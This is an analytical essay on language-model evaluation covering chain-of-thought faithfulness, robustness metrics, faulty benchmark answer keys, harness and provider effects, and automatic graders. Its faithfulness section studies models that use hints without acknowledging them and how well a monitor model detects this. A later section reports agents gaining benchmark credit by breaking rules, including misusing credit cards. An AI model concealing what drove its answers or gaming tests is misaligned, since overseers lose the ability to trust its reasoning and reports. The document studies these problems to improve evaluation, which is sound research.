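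Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) consider existing benchmarks too noisy to show which autoencoder designs are better. Their benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, uses artificial data generated from concepts they chose, so they know exactly which concepts an autoencoder should find and when each one occurs. One design reconstructed the data more accurately by exploiting noise, without learning the right concepts. On a real model, where nobody knows the right concepts, a researcher could easily mistake this for progress. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark as a minimum standard. A method that fails on clean artificial data is unlikely to work on a real model, but one that passes may still fail there.

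### When a model needs its reasoning

The hints in most tests are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down, so METR argues that the results are a poor guide to harder tasks. If a problem takes several steps to work out, the model needs the chain of thought as a scratchpad, and the steps should appear there.

To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some state the answer. Others require a calculation, such as counting the characters in a sentence and adding 4,002. METR classed a clue as requiring reasoning if the model had at most a 1% chance of solving it when it had to answer immediately. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

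METR scored faithfulness under two definitions. The strict one requires the model to acknowledge that it used a clue, while the relaxed one requires only that it show every major step. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model that multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7 but gives a false source for the numbers is faithful only in the relaxed sense. The models weren't reliably faithful in the strict sense, even with difficult clues. But in 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly failed both to show its steps and to mention the clue.

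METR also tested whether another model could tell from the reasoning that a clue had been used. OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, without being told whether there had been a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of the runs that did not. Even when the clues needed no reasoning, it identified about 99% of the runs that used them.

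These figures are impressive, but a false alarm rate of 3.8% is a problem when the behaviour is rare. If ten runs in 10,000 used a clue, o3 would catch nearly all ten but wrongly flag about 380 others. The experiment probably made detection easier, because the models couldn't solve the problems by themselves. Their reasoning contained no genuine solution, so a reader could see that the answer had come from somewhere else. With an easier question, a model can write a good argument for an answer it took from a hint. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

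Newer models follow hints less often, and Anthropic wrote in documents accompanying several Claude releases that hint tests were therefore no longer useful. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, disputes this. It reports tests of thirty models, including ten from Anthropic, all of which still followed some hints. Software developed at Redwood Research did most of the work under human direction. The post's author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

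All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap came from models correcting their own mistakes by chance. Excluding questions that a model could solve in any of five attempts without a hint reduced the median gap to 19 points. A test that uses only wrong hints will therefore overstate how faithful models are when the hints are right.

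The post also found that GPT-5 acknowledged hints fairly often, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most other models and rarely mentioned them. This is worrying for anyone who relies on chains of thought, but the evidence is limited because OpenAI shows users only a summary of the reasoning, which can leave out a hint that the full text mentions. If OpenAI changed how it writes summaries between the two versions, that could explain part of the decline in acknowledgment.

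### Scoring faithfulness without knowing the cause

METR's results are good evidence that low scores on simple hints don't carry over to tasks that need long reasoning. They are much less reassuring about simple decisions. METR expects that a model could take someone's ethnicity or sex into account when reviewing a job application without showing this in its reasoning, because doing so requires no step-by-step reasoning. People also have the most reason to ask for an explanation when the decision is about a loan or a job application.

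Nobody knows the true cause of such decisions in advance, and researchers disagree about whether a faithfulness score means much without it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says that existing tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions about the same kind of explanation, and it calls their validity an open problem. METR describes a further difficulty, which is that researchers have little need to read a model's chain of thought when they can easily find out what the model was really doing.

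It is easier to show that an explanation is unfaithful than that it is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions that contain no hints. If a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, and gives a different argument each time, something other than those arguments probably decided at least one answer. The evaluator doesn't need to know what it was. Models that reason at length did better on such tests but were not entirely faithful. Passing is only weak evidence that a model's explanations are faithful, because a model that never contradicts itself could still have a consistent bias that its explanations leave out.

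Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, then deciding whether that is good enough for the intended use. They think researchers should stop asking whether an explanation method is faithful or not, because every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find a case where the method fails.

A bank can test explanations this way for the causes it is most worried about. It can change only the postcode in a few thousand old applications, count how often the decision changes, and check how often the explanation mentions the postcode in those cases. This is a hint test with a realistic cue, and it needs the same correction for decisions that change by chance. The bank would have to repeat the test for age, sex and every other factor it cares about, and would still miss any cause it didn't think to test.

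## Does robustness tell us anything that accuracy does not?

Repeating and rewording every question takes many times as much compute as running a benchmark once, so it is worth doing only if the results add something to accuracy. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues think the results usually add little, because models become robust on tasks where their accuracy is high.

Rabanser and colleagues answer a version of this objection in their paper on a reliability profile for agents. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, and that it could be perfectly calibrated by always stating full confidence. Similarly, a classifier that never makes a mistake is fair to every group, but this doesn't help us judge classifiers that do make mistakes. Current agents are far from 100% on realistic tasks, and they expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.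 Until agents reach 100%, one may fail the same tasks every time while another with the same accuracy fails different tasks in each run. Developers can debug consistent failures or add safeguards around them, but they can't do this with unpredictable ones.

This reply is correct but doesn't refute Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, who base their case on data from models that were well short of perfect.

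A second objection is that reliability is not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues answer it by letting users reweight or drop measures. Reliability can also be a drawback in training, where a model may need to explore to find better strategies.

### How accuracy limits consistency

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers define their measures. If a model solves a task with probability p, two independent attempts have the same result, both right or both wrong, with probability p² + (1 − p)². Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)², the formula for outcome consistency.

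Accuracy puts a lower limit on both quantities. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. If a is the average accuracy over all tasks, then:

outcome consistency ≥ (2a − 1)²

| Accuracy | Lowest possible agreement between two attempts | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Expected score at that limit with five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
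| 80% | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

If an agent is 95% accurate, an evaluator can therefore conclude, without repeating any task, that its true outcome consistency is at least 0.81. This minimum is the same for 20% accuracy as for 80%, because repeated failures also count as consistent.

The exact relationship is:

outcome consistency = (2a − 1)² + 4V

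V is the variance of the success probability across tasks. The hypothetical Models A and B both have an accuracy of 0.8, so the first term is 0.36 for both. Model A has a V of 0.16, which brings its total to 1. Model B has the same chance of success on every task, so its V is 0. Only V contains information that accuracy doesn't.

Rabanser and colleagues say they normalise the measure by the largest variance possible at a given accuracy, but their formula divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible at any accuracy, so the measure is still linked to accuracy. Dividing by a(1 − a) would give V/(a(1 − a)), which is 1 for Model A and 0 for Model B. Its lower limit does not rise with accuracy.

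Using only five runs inflates scores, turning a true score of C into 0.2 + 0.8C on average. This raises the scores of inconsistent agents most and shrinks the differences between agents by a fifth. An evaluator can correct for it by subtracting 0.2 from the score and dividing the result by 0.8.

This correction lowers the score of the least accurate agent, which solved 16.7% of its tasks, from 0.80 to 0.75, and that of the most accurate agent, which solved 80%, from 0.85 to 0.81. Dividing by a(1 − a) as well gives about 0.55 and 0.71. These figures are rough because they pool two benchmarks, and two agents are too few to show a trend. But the more accurate agent remains more consistent after both adjustments, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would expect.

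Their own measure depends less on accuracy. At 99% accuracy, at least 76% of the questions must have the same output in all 24 versions, but at 96% the minimum is only 4%, so arithmetic alone can't explain the strong correlation they found.

### The random baseline

The random baseline that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used ignores differences in difficulty between questions. Those differences alone can produce a gap as large as the one Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found.

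A hypothetical model classifies 100 film reviews, each in 24 versions. It classifies 90 of the reviews correctly in every version and has a 60% chance of being right on each version of the other ten. Its accuracy is 96%, from which the baseline predicts that 38% of the reviews will get the same answer in every version. The actual figure is 90%, 52 points higher. On IMDB, the real models exceeded the baseline by 43.4 points on average.

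The imaginary model has no special ability to cope with new wordings. Most reviews are easy for it, and it guesses on the rest. This fits the view that difficulty determines robustness, but it means beating the baseline isn't evidence of anything more.

A better comparison would repeat each question in the same wording to estimate the chance of success, then check whether rewording causes further disagreement. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, using four models and about 400 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7.

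In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, two answers to the same question differed in correctness more often when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, one answer was right and the other wrong in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it got only about 1% of the questions right.

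Faulty paraphrases could account for some of this. Human annotators disagreed with the study's automatic checks on 2–3% of the paraphrases they examined. If all of those were faulty, up to about 6% of the comparisons between wordings would include a faulty paraphrase. That is less than the 10.6-point gap for Qwen-3 8B. Wording therefore seems to affect answers beyond what difficulty and chance explain, at least for these four models. None of them is among the leading models of 2026.

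### Models with nearly equal accuracy

The same paper provides the most direct evidence on whether robustness distinguishes equally accurate models. Faghih and colleagues compared about 20 open and closed models on each of six benchmarks, covering facts, mathematics, general knowledge and the use of software tools. They call the share of a question's wordings that a model answers correctly the question's accessibility, A. From this they estimate two scores for k different wordings:

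Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)^k

Reliable@k = average of A^k

Access@k is the chance that at least one of the k wordings succeeds, and Reliable@k is the chance that they all do. Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most two points.

Opposite rankings among near-ties are largely built into the definitions, because for k = 2 the two scores always add up to twice the average accessibility. If two models have the same average, a lead on one score comes with an equal deficit on the other. The size of the differences therefore matters more than how often the rankings are opposite. In 11 of the 118 pairs, the models differed by more than two points on both scores, and in eight of those the differences were statistically significant in both directions.

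On MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B were within 0.1 points of each other in average accessibility, but LLaMA-3 was 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5. LLaMA-3 is therefore the better choice for someone who needs correct answers however a question is worded, and LLaMA-3.1 for someone who can check an answer and ask again.

Faghih and colleagues also tested how well ordinary accuracy identifies the more robust model. They compared 164 pairs of models with accuracies within three points of each other. In 40 pairs (24%), the more accurate model had fewer questions that it answered correctly in every wording, and in 16 of those the difference was statistically significant. Picking a model from each pair at random would be wrong about half the time. Across all the models, the rankings by accuracy and by robustness had a Kendall's τ of 0.83 to 0.93, so more than 90%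 of pairs were in the same order.

These results largely reconcile the two sides. Accuracy is a good guide to which of two models is more robust when their accuracies clearly differ, but a weak one when they are within a few points of each other.

Accuracy can also understate how much a model has changed. When Faghih and colleagues switched on long reasoning in Qwen3 models, accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 3.0 points, but the share of questions answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9. Both measures moved in the same direction, as the mastery view predicts, but a developer who tracked only accuracy would have underestimated the harm to users who need dependable answers.

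### Hard tasks and small models

Rabanser and colleagues offer another kind of evidence against the mastery view. They found no clear relationship between an agent's robustness and the difficulty of its tasks, which GAIA sorts into three levels. Agents that coped well with disruptions on easy tasks tended to do so on hard ones too. They suggest that robustness may depend more on a model's design or training than on how well it reasons about a task, which is nearly the opposite of what Ashury-Tahan and colleagues concluded.

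But the finding mainly concerns tool faults and changed formats. Robustness to paraphrased instructions, which is much closer to what Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested, was less stable across difficulty levels. Most agents also scored close to the maximum for tool faults and changed formats, so there was little variation that difficulty could explain.

The two groups also measure robustness differently. Rabanser and colleagues use a ratio of accuracies, so an agent that loses a tenth of its accuracy on both easy and hard tasks gets the same robustness score on both, even if the share of tasks with an unchanged result differs greatly.

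On GAIA, some agents became less consistent on harder tasks and others became more consistent. The formula for outcome consistency can produce both patterns. Its lower limit falls from 0.64 to 0 as accuracy drops from 90% to 50%, then rises back to 0.64 as accuracy drops to 10%. A strong agent may therefore look less consistent on harder tasks, while a weak agent may look more consistent because it fails them every time.

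For the same reason, the finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones is hard to interpret if it refers to success and failure. It is more informative if it refers to the actions agents take, because an agent can repeat the same steps whether or not it succeeds. Accuracy doesn't measure such differences in procedure, though they matter only to users who need a predictable procedure, such as a company that has to audit each step.

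### Failures on easy questions

If mastery brings robustness, a model should rarely fail on questions that are easy for it. Humanity's First Exam, by Kelly and colleagues, uses a strict score that requires 16 right answers per family. The five best models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt.

If failures were independent, a model with 96% accuracy would pass 52% of the families (0.96^16), and one with 98% accuracy would pass 72%. If all the failures fell in families that a model always gets wrong, its strict score would equal its accuracy, 96–98%. The five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, so their failures were only partly clustered, and accuracy alone was not enough to calculate their strict scores.

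The results also resemble those from IMDB, where models with 95–97% accuracy gave the same output for all 24 versions of a review in 81–94% of cases. The tests are very different, however, because the IMDB measure requires agreement rather than correctness, and Google DeepMind deliberately chose prompts that some model had failed. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues treat such figures as a sign that models are ready for use, while Kelly and colleagues treat them as a serious lack of reliability. They disagree more about how much inconsistency is acceptable than about how models behave.

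In a 2024 *Nature* article, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou and colleagues reported that larger models still failed on easy tasks. Rabanser and colleagues cite the article as evidence that a highly capable system can be unreliable. The models it covers are now several generations old, so it is no guide to current failure rates, but it was an early challenge to the assumption that more capable models would do simple tasks reliably.

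### Predicting which questions a model will fail

Users can work around predictable failures. *General Scales* (2025) predicts a model's success on each question from the abilities the question demands. For example, an evaluator might rate questions separately for specialist knowledge and multi-step arithmetic. If a model has done well on demanding knowledge questions but badly on long calculations, the evaluator would expect it to name a rare disease correctly but miscalculate a complicated dose. An average accuracy of 80% would give the same forecast for both questions.

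This approach assumes that difficulty determines success, but it forecasts the result on each question instead of giving a single average. It should work well for a model like Model A, whose failures are fixed. It can't predict failures that come from chance, and it would struggle to predict those caused by wording, because two equivalent wordings require almost the same abilities.

Another option is to rely on the model's own confidence. Rabanser and colleagues ranked tasks by each agent's stated confidence and checked whether accuracy rose when they kept only the top-ranked tasks. On GAIA, accuracy rose modestly for most agents. On τ-bench, for most agents, this worked no better than dropping tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed a modest ability to identify their own failures.

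### What would settle the question

The existing studies don't test the same models on the same tasks. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used only open-weight models, while Rabanser and colleagues used only models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Faghih and colleagues included both open and closed models, but mostly tested them without long reasoning.

A better experiment would run the leading open and closed models on tasks ranging from nearly solved to very hard. It would ask each question in several wordings, and repeat each wording several times to separate the effect of wording from chance. The researchers would then use a measure such as Reliable@k or V/(a(1 − a)) to compare models with nearly equal accuracy on the same task, so that differences between easy and hard datasets don't drive the result.

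If equally accurate models were also equally robust once accuracy passed about 95%, separate robustness tests would add little on tasks where models score that high. But if one model stayed more robust than equally accurate ones on new questions and new wordings, robustness tests would reveal a lasting difference that accuracy does not measure.

The experiment would need far more than the 100 questions per dataset that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used. If two models are each stable on about 90% of questions and their results are independent, measuring the difference between them with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,800 questions. The wordings would also need careful checking, because at such high accuracy a few faulty questions could outnumber the models' real mistakes.

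## How faulty test items and test settings change a score

Faulty questions matter most when models are nearly perfect. Suppose 3% of the stored answers in a test are wrong, and a correct answer to those questions never matches the key. A model that answers everything correctly then scores 97%. If e is the share of wrong keys and a is the model's true accuracy, then:

recorded accuracy = (1 − e) × a

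| True accuracy | Recorded accuracy with 3% wrong keys | Share of recorded failures on questions with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 6% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 24% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 76% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 100% |

Errors in the answer key lower a weak model's score only slightly, but they cause most of the recorded failures of a very good model. They also hide differences between the best models. If 3% of the key is wrong, a model that is wrong on 1% of questions has a recorded failure rate of 4.0%, and one that makes twice as many mistakes has a rate of 4.9%. On a 300-question test, that is a difference of about three questions.

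Faulty questions may even affect how the best models rank. A model gains a point for a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key, or if it memorised the key during training.

### Platinum benchmarks

Developers often stop using a benchmark once the best models reach 90–95%, because they assume that the remaining errors come from the test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* by correcting or removing faulty questions in samples from fifteen older benchmarks. A model should be able to score 100% on the resulting "platinum benchmarks".

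They gave each question to several leading models and then examined by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the stored answer if it was wrong but the question was sound, and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One GSM8K problem, for example, begins with ten stalls and later refers to twenty. A question in SVAMP, another set of simple maths problems, gives the number of bags as 14 and then asks how many bags there are, but the stored answer was 2.

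Removing 27 questions and correcting three in a sample of 300 SVAMP questions reduced the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. In a GSM8K sample of the same size, removing 26 questions and correcting one reduced the average from 10.1 to 5.2. On most of the benchmarks tested, faulty questions caused more than half of the recorded errors.

The formula above is too pessimistic for some tests, including GSM8K. On average, each model's answer differed from the stored answer on only about five of the 27 faulty questions. A badly written question can still have an obvious intended meaning, and some models may have seen the answers in training.

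Even after the cleaning, almost every model made real mistakes on almost every benchmark, apart from the easiest arithmetic. Most models failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink", where "it" means the coffee.

Removing the faulty questions also let Vendrow and colleagues look for patterns in the models' errors. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. A June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up answers that were already whole numbers. In one example, it correctly divided 4,422 students by six seats per bus to get 737, then added a bus because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. All the models in the study date from January 2025 or earlier, so these failure rates can't be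 assumed to hold for current models.

The method reviews only questions that some model failed, so it misses faulty questions on which every model's answer matches the key. For the same reason, a reviewer who is too quick to call a question ambiguous will remove real failures and make the models look better than they are. However, the sample of MMLU maths questions shared 100 questions with MMLU-Redux, a set that 14 experts had checked separately, and the two sets of answers differed on only one, where an expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

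### Wrong keys in τ-bench

Answer keys for agent tasks are harder to write because they have to specify everything the agent should have changed. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited τ-bench and listed corrections to 24 of its 50 airline tasks.

In one task, a customer complains about a delay but doesn't want to change or cancel the flight. The airline's policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key requires a $150 certificate, so an agent can pass only by breaking the policy. Another key charges a customer for two bags that should be free. Other keys accept only one of several valid outcomes.

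Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faults limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. If all 24 airline faults made success impossible, the limit would be 52%. But some corrections only remove an unnecessary search or calculation from the reference solution, so they don't change the final database. And when the answer key accepts only one of several valid outcomes, an agent may happen to choose that one.

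Many instructions were also vague, including 31 of the 50 for the airline and 53 of the 115 for the shop. For example, a customer might have two cards on file and ask to pay with "the credit card", but the answer key accepts only one of them.

The researchers corrected the keys, rewrote the vague instructions, and ran three models on both versions of the airline tasks:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
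|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place on the original tasks to first on the corrected ones. With only 50 tasks, the six-point range in the original scores could easily be due to chance, but GPT-5's 20-point lead over Qwen on the corrected tasks is less likely to be.

Faulty tasks can also make an improvement look more or less useful than it is. Cuadron and colleagues tested a safeguard that reminds an agent of the rules and makes it ask the user for confirmation before it changes anything. The safeguard raised GPT-5's score by 17.3 points on the original airline tasks but by only 3.1 on the corrected ones. For the other two models, the gain was larger on the corrected tasks, increasing from 14.0 to 19.7 points for Qwen and from 4.7 to 8.2 for Claude.

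In March 2026, the benchmark's maintainers released corrected tasks in a new version, τ³-bench. They now describe the original release by Yao and colleagues as outdated.

### Why wrong keys make agents look overconfident

Suppose an agent is 90% confident on each of 100 tasks and solves 90 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. If errors in the answer key cause nine of its correct solutions to be marked wrong, the test records 81 successes. The expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.09, although the agent's solutions are the same.

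Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set of airline tasks with the 26 that have no known faults. They found that predictability and safety improved for almost all agents on the clean tasks, while consistency and robustness did not improve reliably. Princeton's website lists the results of 13 agents, in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for the full set and the *Benchmark* page for the clean one. Their averages are:

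| Measure | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Compliance | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The accuracy figures imply that the agents passed only about a quarter of the faulty tasks. For GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, one of the 13 agents, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page gives an accuracy of 51.6% and a calibration of 0.676 on all the tasks, and the page for the clean tasks gives 67.7% and 0.810.

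Faulty tasks explain only part of the overconfidence. Average calibration fell 0.46 short of a perfect score on the full set and 0.32 short on the clean set. Discrimination hardly changed, so wrong answer keys don't seem to be the main reason agents struggle to recognise their own failures. Robustness also stayed almost the same, perhaps because it is a ratio of two accuracies and wrong keys lower both by a similar proportion.

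The answer key may not explain all of the improvement in calibration. Compliance also rose when the 24 tasks were removed, although an LLM judge scores it and the result shouldn't depend on the key. Those tasks were probably harder or more confusing in other ways, and agents may be more overconfident on such tasks regardless of whether the answer key is correct.

### Temperature, scaffolds and providers

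A sound task can fail because of the computer that runs it. *Veritas* (2026) reports a check of 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. The reference solutions failed the tests for 22 tasks and produced no verdict on ten more, and the software for another task wouldn't install. Even a perfect agent could not have shown that it had solved these 33 tasks on that setup, but they may work on other setups, so they aren't necessarily faulty.

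Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined how much the choice of test settings affects published scores. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, evaluators rarely disclose many of the settings that matter.

Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running benchmarks and found that they used different prompts and temperatures for the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. One used a temperature of 0, another 0.5 and another 1.0. The same model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so some of that range may be chance.

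The scaffold affects scores more in tests of agents. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

The largest differences came from the companies that host the models. Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, but some cut off its replies, return empty ones or pass on the wrong settings. Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond through 15 providers, and the model scored about 80% with two of them and below 40% with two others. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and standard ones.

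The low figure reflects the provider's faults as well as the model's performance, so it is useful to that provider's customers but misleading as a description of the model. Newer models tended to have more of these problems than established ones, so scores are least dependable just after a release, when most people want them.

Sometimes part of a test doesn't run. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it would have done on the other 23.

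### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort with each:

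| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at max effort to more than 80 at low effort. Scores vary with effort by 45 points on the Standard harness but only about three on the other, so someone who tested only one harness could reach opposite conclusions about whether extra reasoning helps, depending on which one they used.

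ARC Prize considers both results valid. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the tools its developer made for it. A company that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's features would learn more from the Provider Adapter result, but it isn't fair to compare that result with the Standard harness score of another company's model.

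### Runs that break the rules

An agent can pass some benchmarks without solving the tasks, so an evaluator also has to decide how to count runs in which it broke the rules. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 60 properly, gets credit for another 15 by breaking the rules, and fails 25. There are three ways to calculate the score:

| Treatment of the 15 runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
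| Count as successes | 75/100 | 75% |
| Count as failures | 60/100 | 60% |
| Leave out | 60/85 | 71% |

If an agent breaks the rules in some test runs, counting those runs as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Counting them as failures may underestimate its ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks within the rules. Leaving them out assumes that it would have solved those tasks as often as the rest, which is too generous if agents break rules mainly when they are stuck.

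The 60% figure is most relevant to someone who needs proper solutions from the agent as it is. For a researcher who wants to know what the agent could do if it followed the rules, 60% is the minimum and 75% is the maximum, provided the 25 failures would still be failures.

All of this depends on someone finding the rule-breaking runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind the Princeton website, describes how researchers used a language model to inspect agents' logs and found previously unreported problems, such as agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks. The researchers also published all the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), far too many for people to read without help.

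### Remedies and their costs

**Auditing the items.** When a program marks a task, part of the audit can be automated. The reference solution should pass, an agent that does nothing should fail, and the verdict should be the same each time. *Veritas* describes checks of this kind on 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks, two of which gave different verdicts when repeated. These checks need computing time but little human work. They would not have caught the fault in the $150 certificate task, because the reference solution matched the incorrect answer key. A person had to compare the key with the airline's policy to find it.

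Removing faulty items also makes a test smaller. Vendrow and colleagues discarded 352 of the 600 questions in their sample of one image benchmark. Cutting the airline tasks from 50 to 26 increases the standard error of a score by more than a third. Correcting the items keeps the test at full size but takes more work. With either method, evaluators have to rerun old models before comparing them with new ones.

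An evaluator can, with very little effort, list the prompt, temperature, scaffold, provider, reply limit and any items that didn't run. Readers can then see whether two scores are comparable. Reproducing a score takes much more work, which The Decoder reports is a major reason why independent tests of open models are slow.

The error bars for Humanity's First Exam come from resampling whole families of similar prompts. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise resamples whole templates. Its 201 agent tasks come from 47 templates, with four or five tasks per template.

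To estimate the error bar on a score, the evaluator draws 47 templates at random, allowing repeats, and computes the score on all their tasks. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the scores gives the error bar. For a score of 80%, the standard error would be 2.8 points if the 201 tasks were unrelated, and 5.8 points if the model always passed or failed all of a template's tasks together. The true value lies between the two. To compare two models, the evaluator should compute the difference between their scores in each draw, because an unusually hard template lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels out.

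This requires no extra model runs, but the wider error bars mean an evaluator can report fewer differences with confidence. Readers also need to know what the bars represent, because this varies. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page, they run from the lowest to the highest result across repeated runs, while Rabanser and colleagues use one standard error in each direction. These error bars don't correct for wrong answers in the key. If 3% of the key is wrong, a test ten times as large would only estimate the same wrong score more precisely.

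**Reporting several settings** is the most expensive remedy for large agent benchmarks. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each, or roughly $358,500 in total. An evaluator with less money could run the whole benchmark once and repeat a random sample of tasks under other settings. The sample would detect a gap as large as Astra's, but not a difference of two or three points.

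## Do automatic graders notice mistakes?

A score is wrong if the grader misses mistakes or marks down good answers, even when the test items are sound and the settings are fixed. Evaluators often grade long answers, proofs and agents automatically, using either LLM judges or formulas that compare two texts.

Researchers test a grader by adding a known mistake to a good output and having the grader score both versions. If the score doesn't fall, the grader has missed the mistake. They also make versions with increasingly serious mistakes and check whether the score falls further each time. They need to test harmless changes too, such as paraphrases, because a grader that lowers the score after any change can't tell a mistake from a rewording.

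### Why word overlap misses a wrong dose

The older formulas count the words an output shares with a reference text. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. BLEU combines matches of one to four words in a row. Suppose the reference is "The patient should take 10 mg twice a day and should not drink alcohol."

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
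| The patient should take **100** mg twice a day and should not drink alcohol | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| The patient should take 10 mg twice a day and should drink alcohol | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Two 10 mg doses daily are needed, and alcohol must be avoided | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two outputs could harm the patient, but they score far higher than the third, which is correct. Changing a number or dropping "not" alters only one word out of fourteen.

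BERTScore compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word in its context, so "daily" can match "a day". COMET is trained on people's ratings of translations, so it can learn which differences people penalise. Both handle paraphrases better than metrics that count matching words, but they may still miss a wrong dose, since "10" and "100" appear in similar contexts and tend to have similar embeddings. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) reports this problem with short AI-written hotel descriptions. Embedding similarity stayed high even when a description contained a detail that its source didn't support, because the texts were about the same topic.

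In *EvalSense*, Dejl and Pearson (2026) compared several kinds of grader on clinical notes. They had a model rewrite the notes with no change in meaning, minor changes to the content, or major changes to the meaning. They then measured the correlation between each grader's scores and the amount of damage, where 1 is perfect. The correlation was 0.05 for ROUGE-2, 0.30 for BLEU, 0.43 for BERTScore, and between 0.92 and 0.999 for LLM judges. Even a judge with only 8 billion parameters had a correlation above 0.99. However, this test only requires a judge to rank three clearly different versions, so a judge could do very well and still miss a single wrong dose.

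### Six levels of damage

Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, used a finer scale to find out whether damaged texts can replace human ratings when researchers choose a metric. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model rewrites reference texts at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase (0) to severe hallucination (5), and the researchers measure how well each metric's scores follow the levels.
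2. The researchers measure how well the same metrics follow people's ratings of real outputs.
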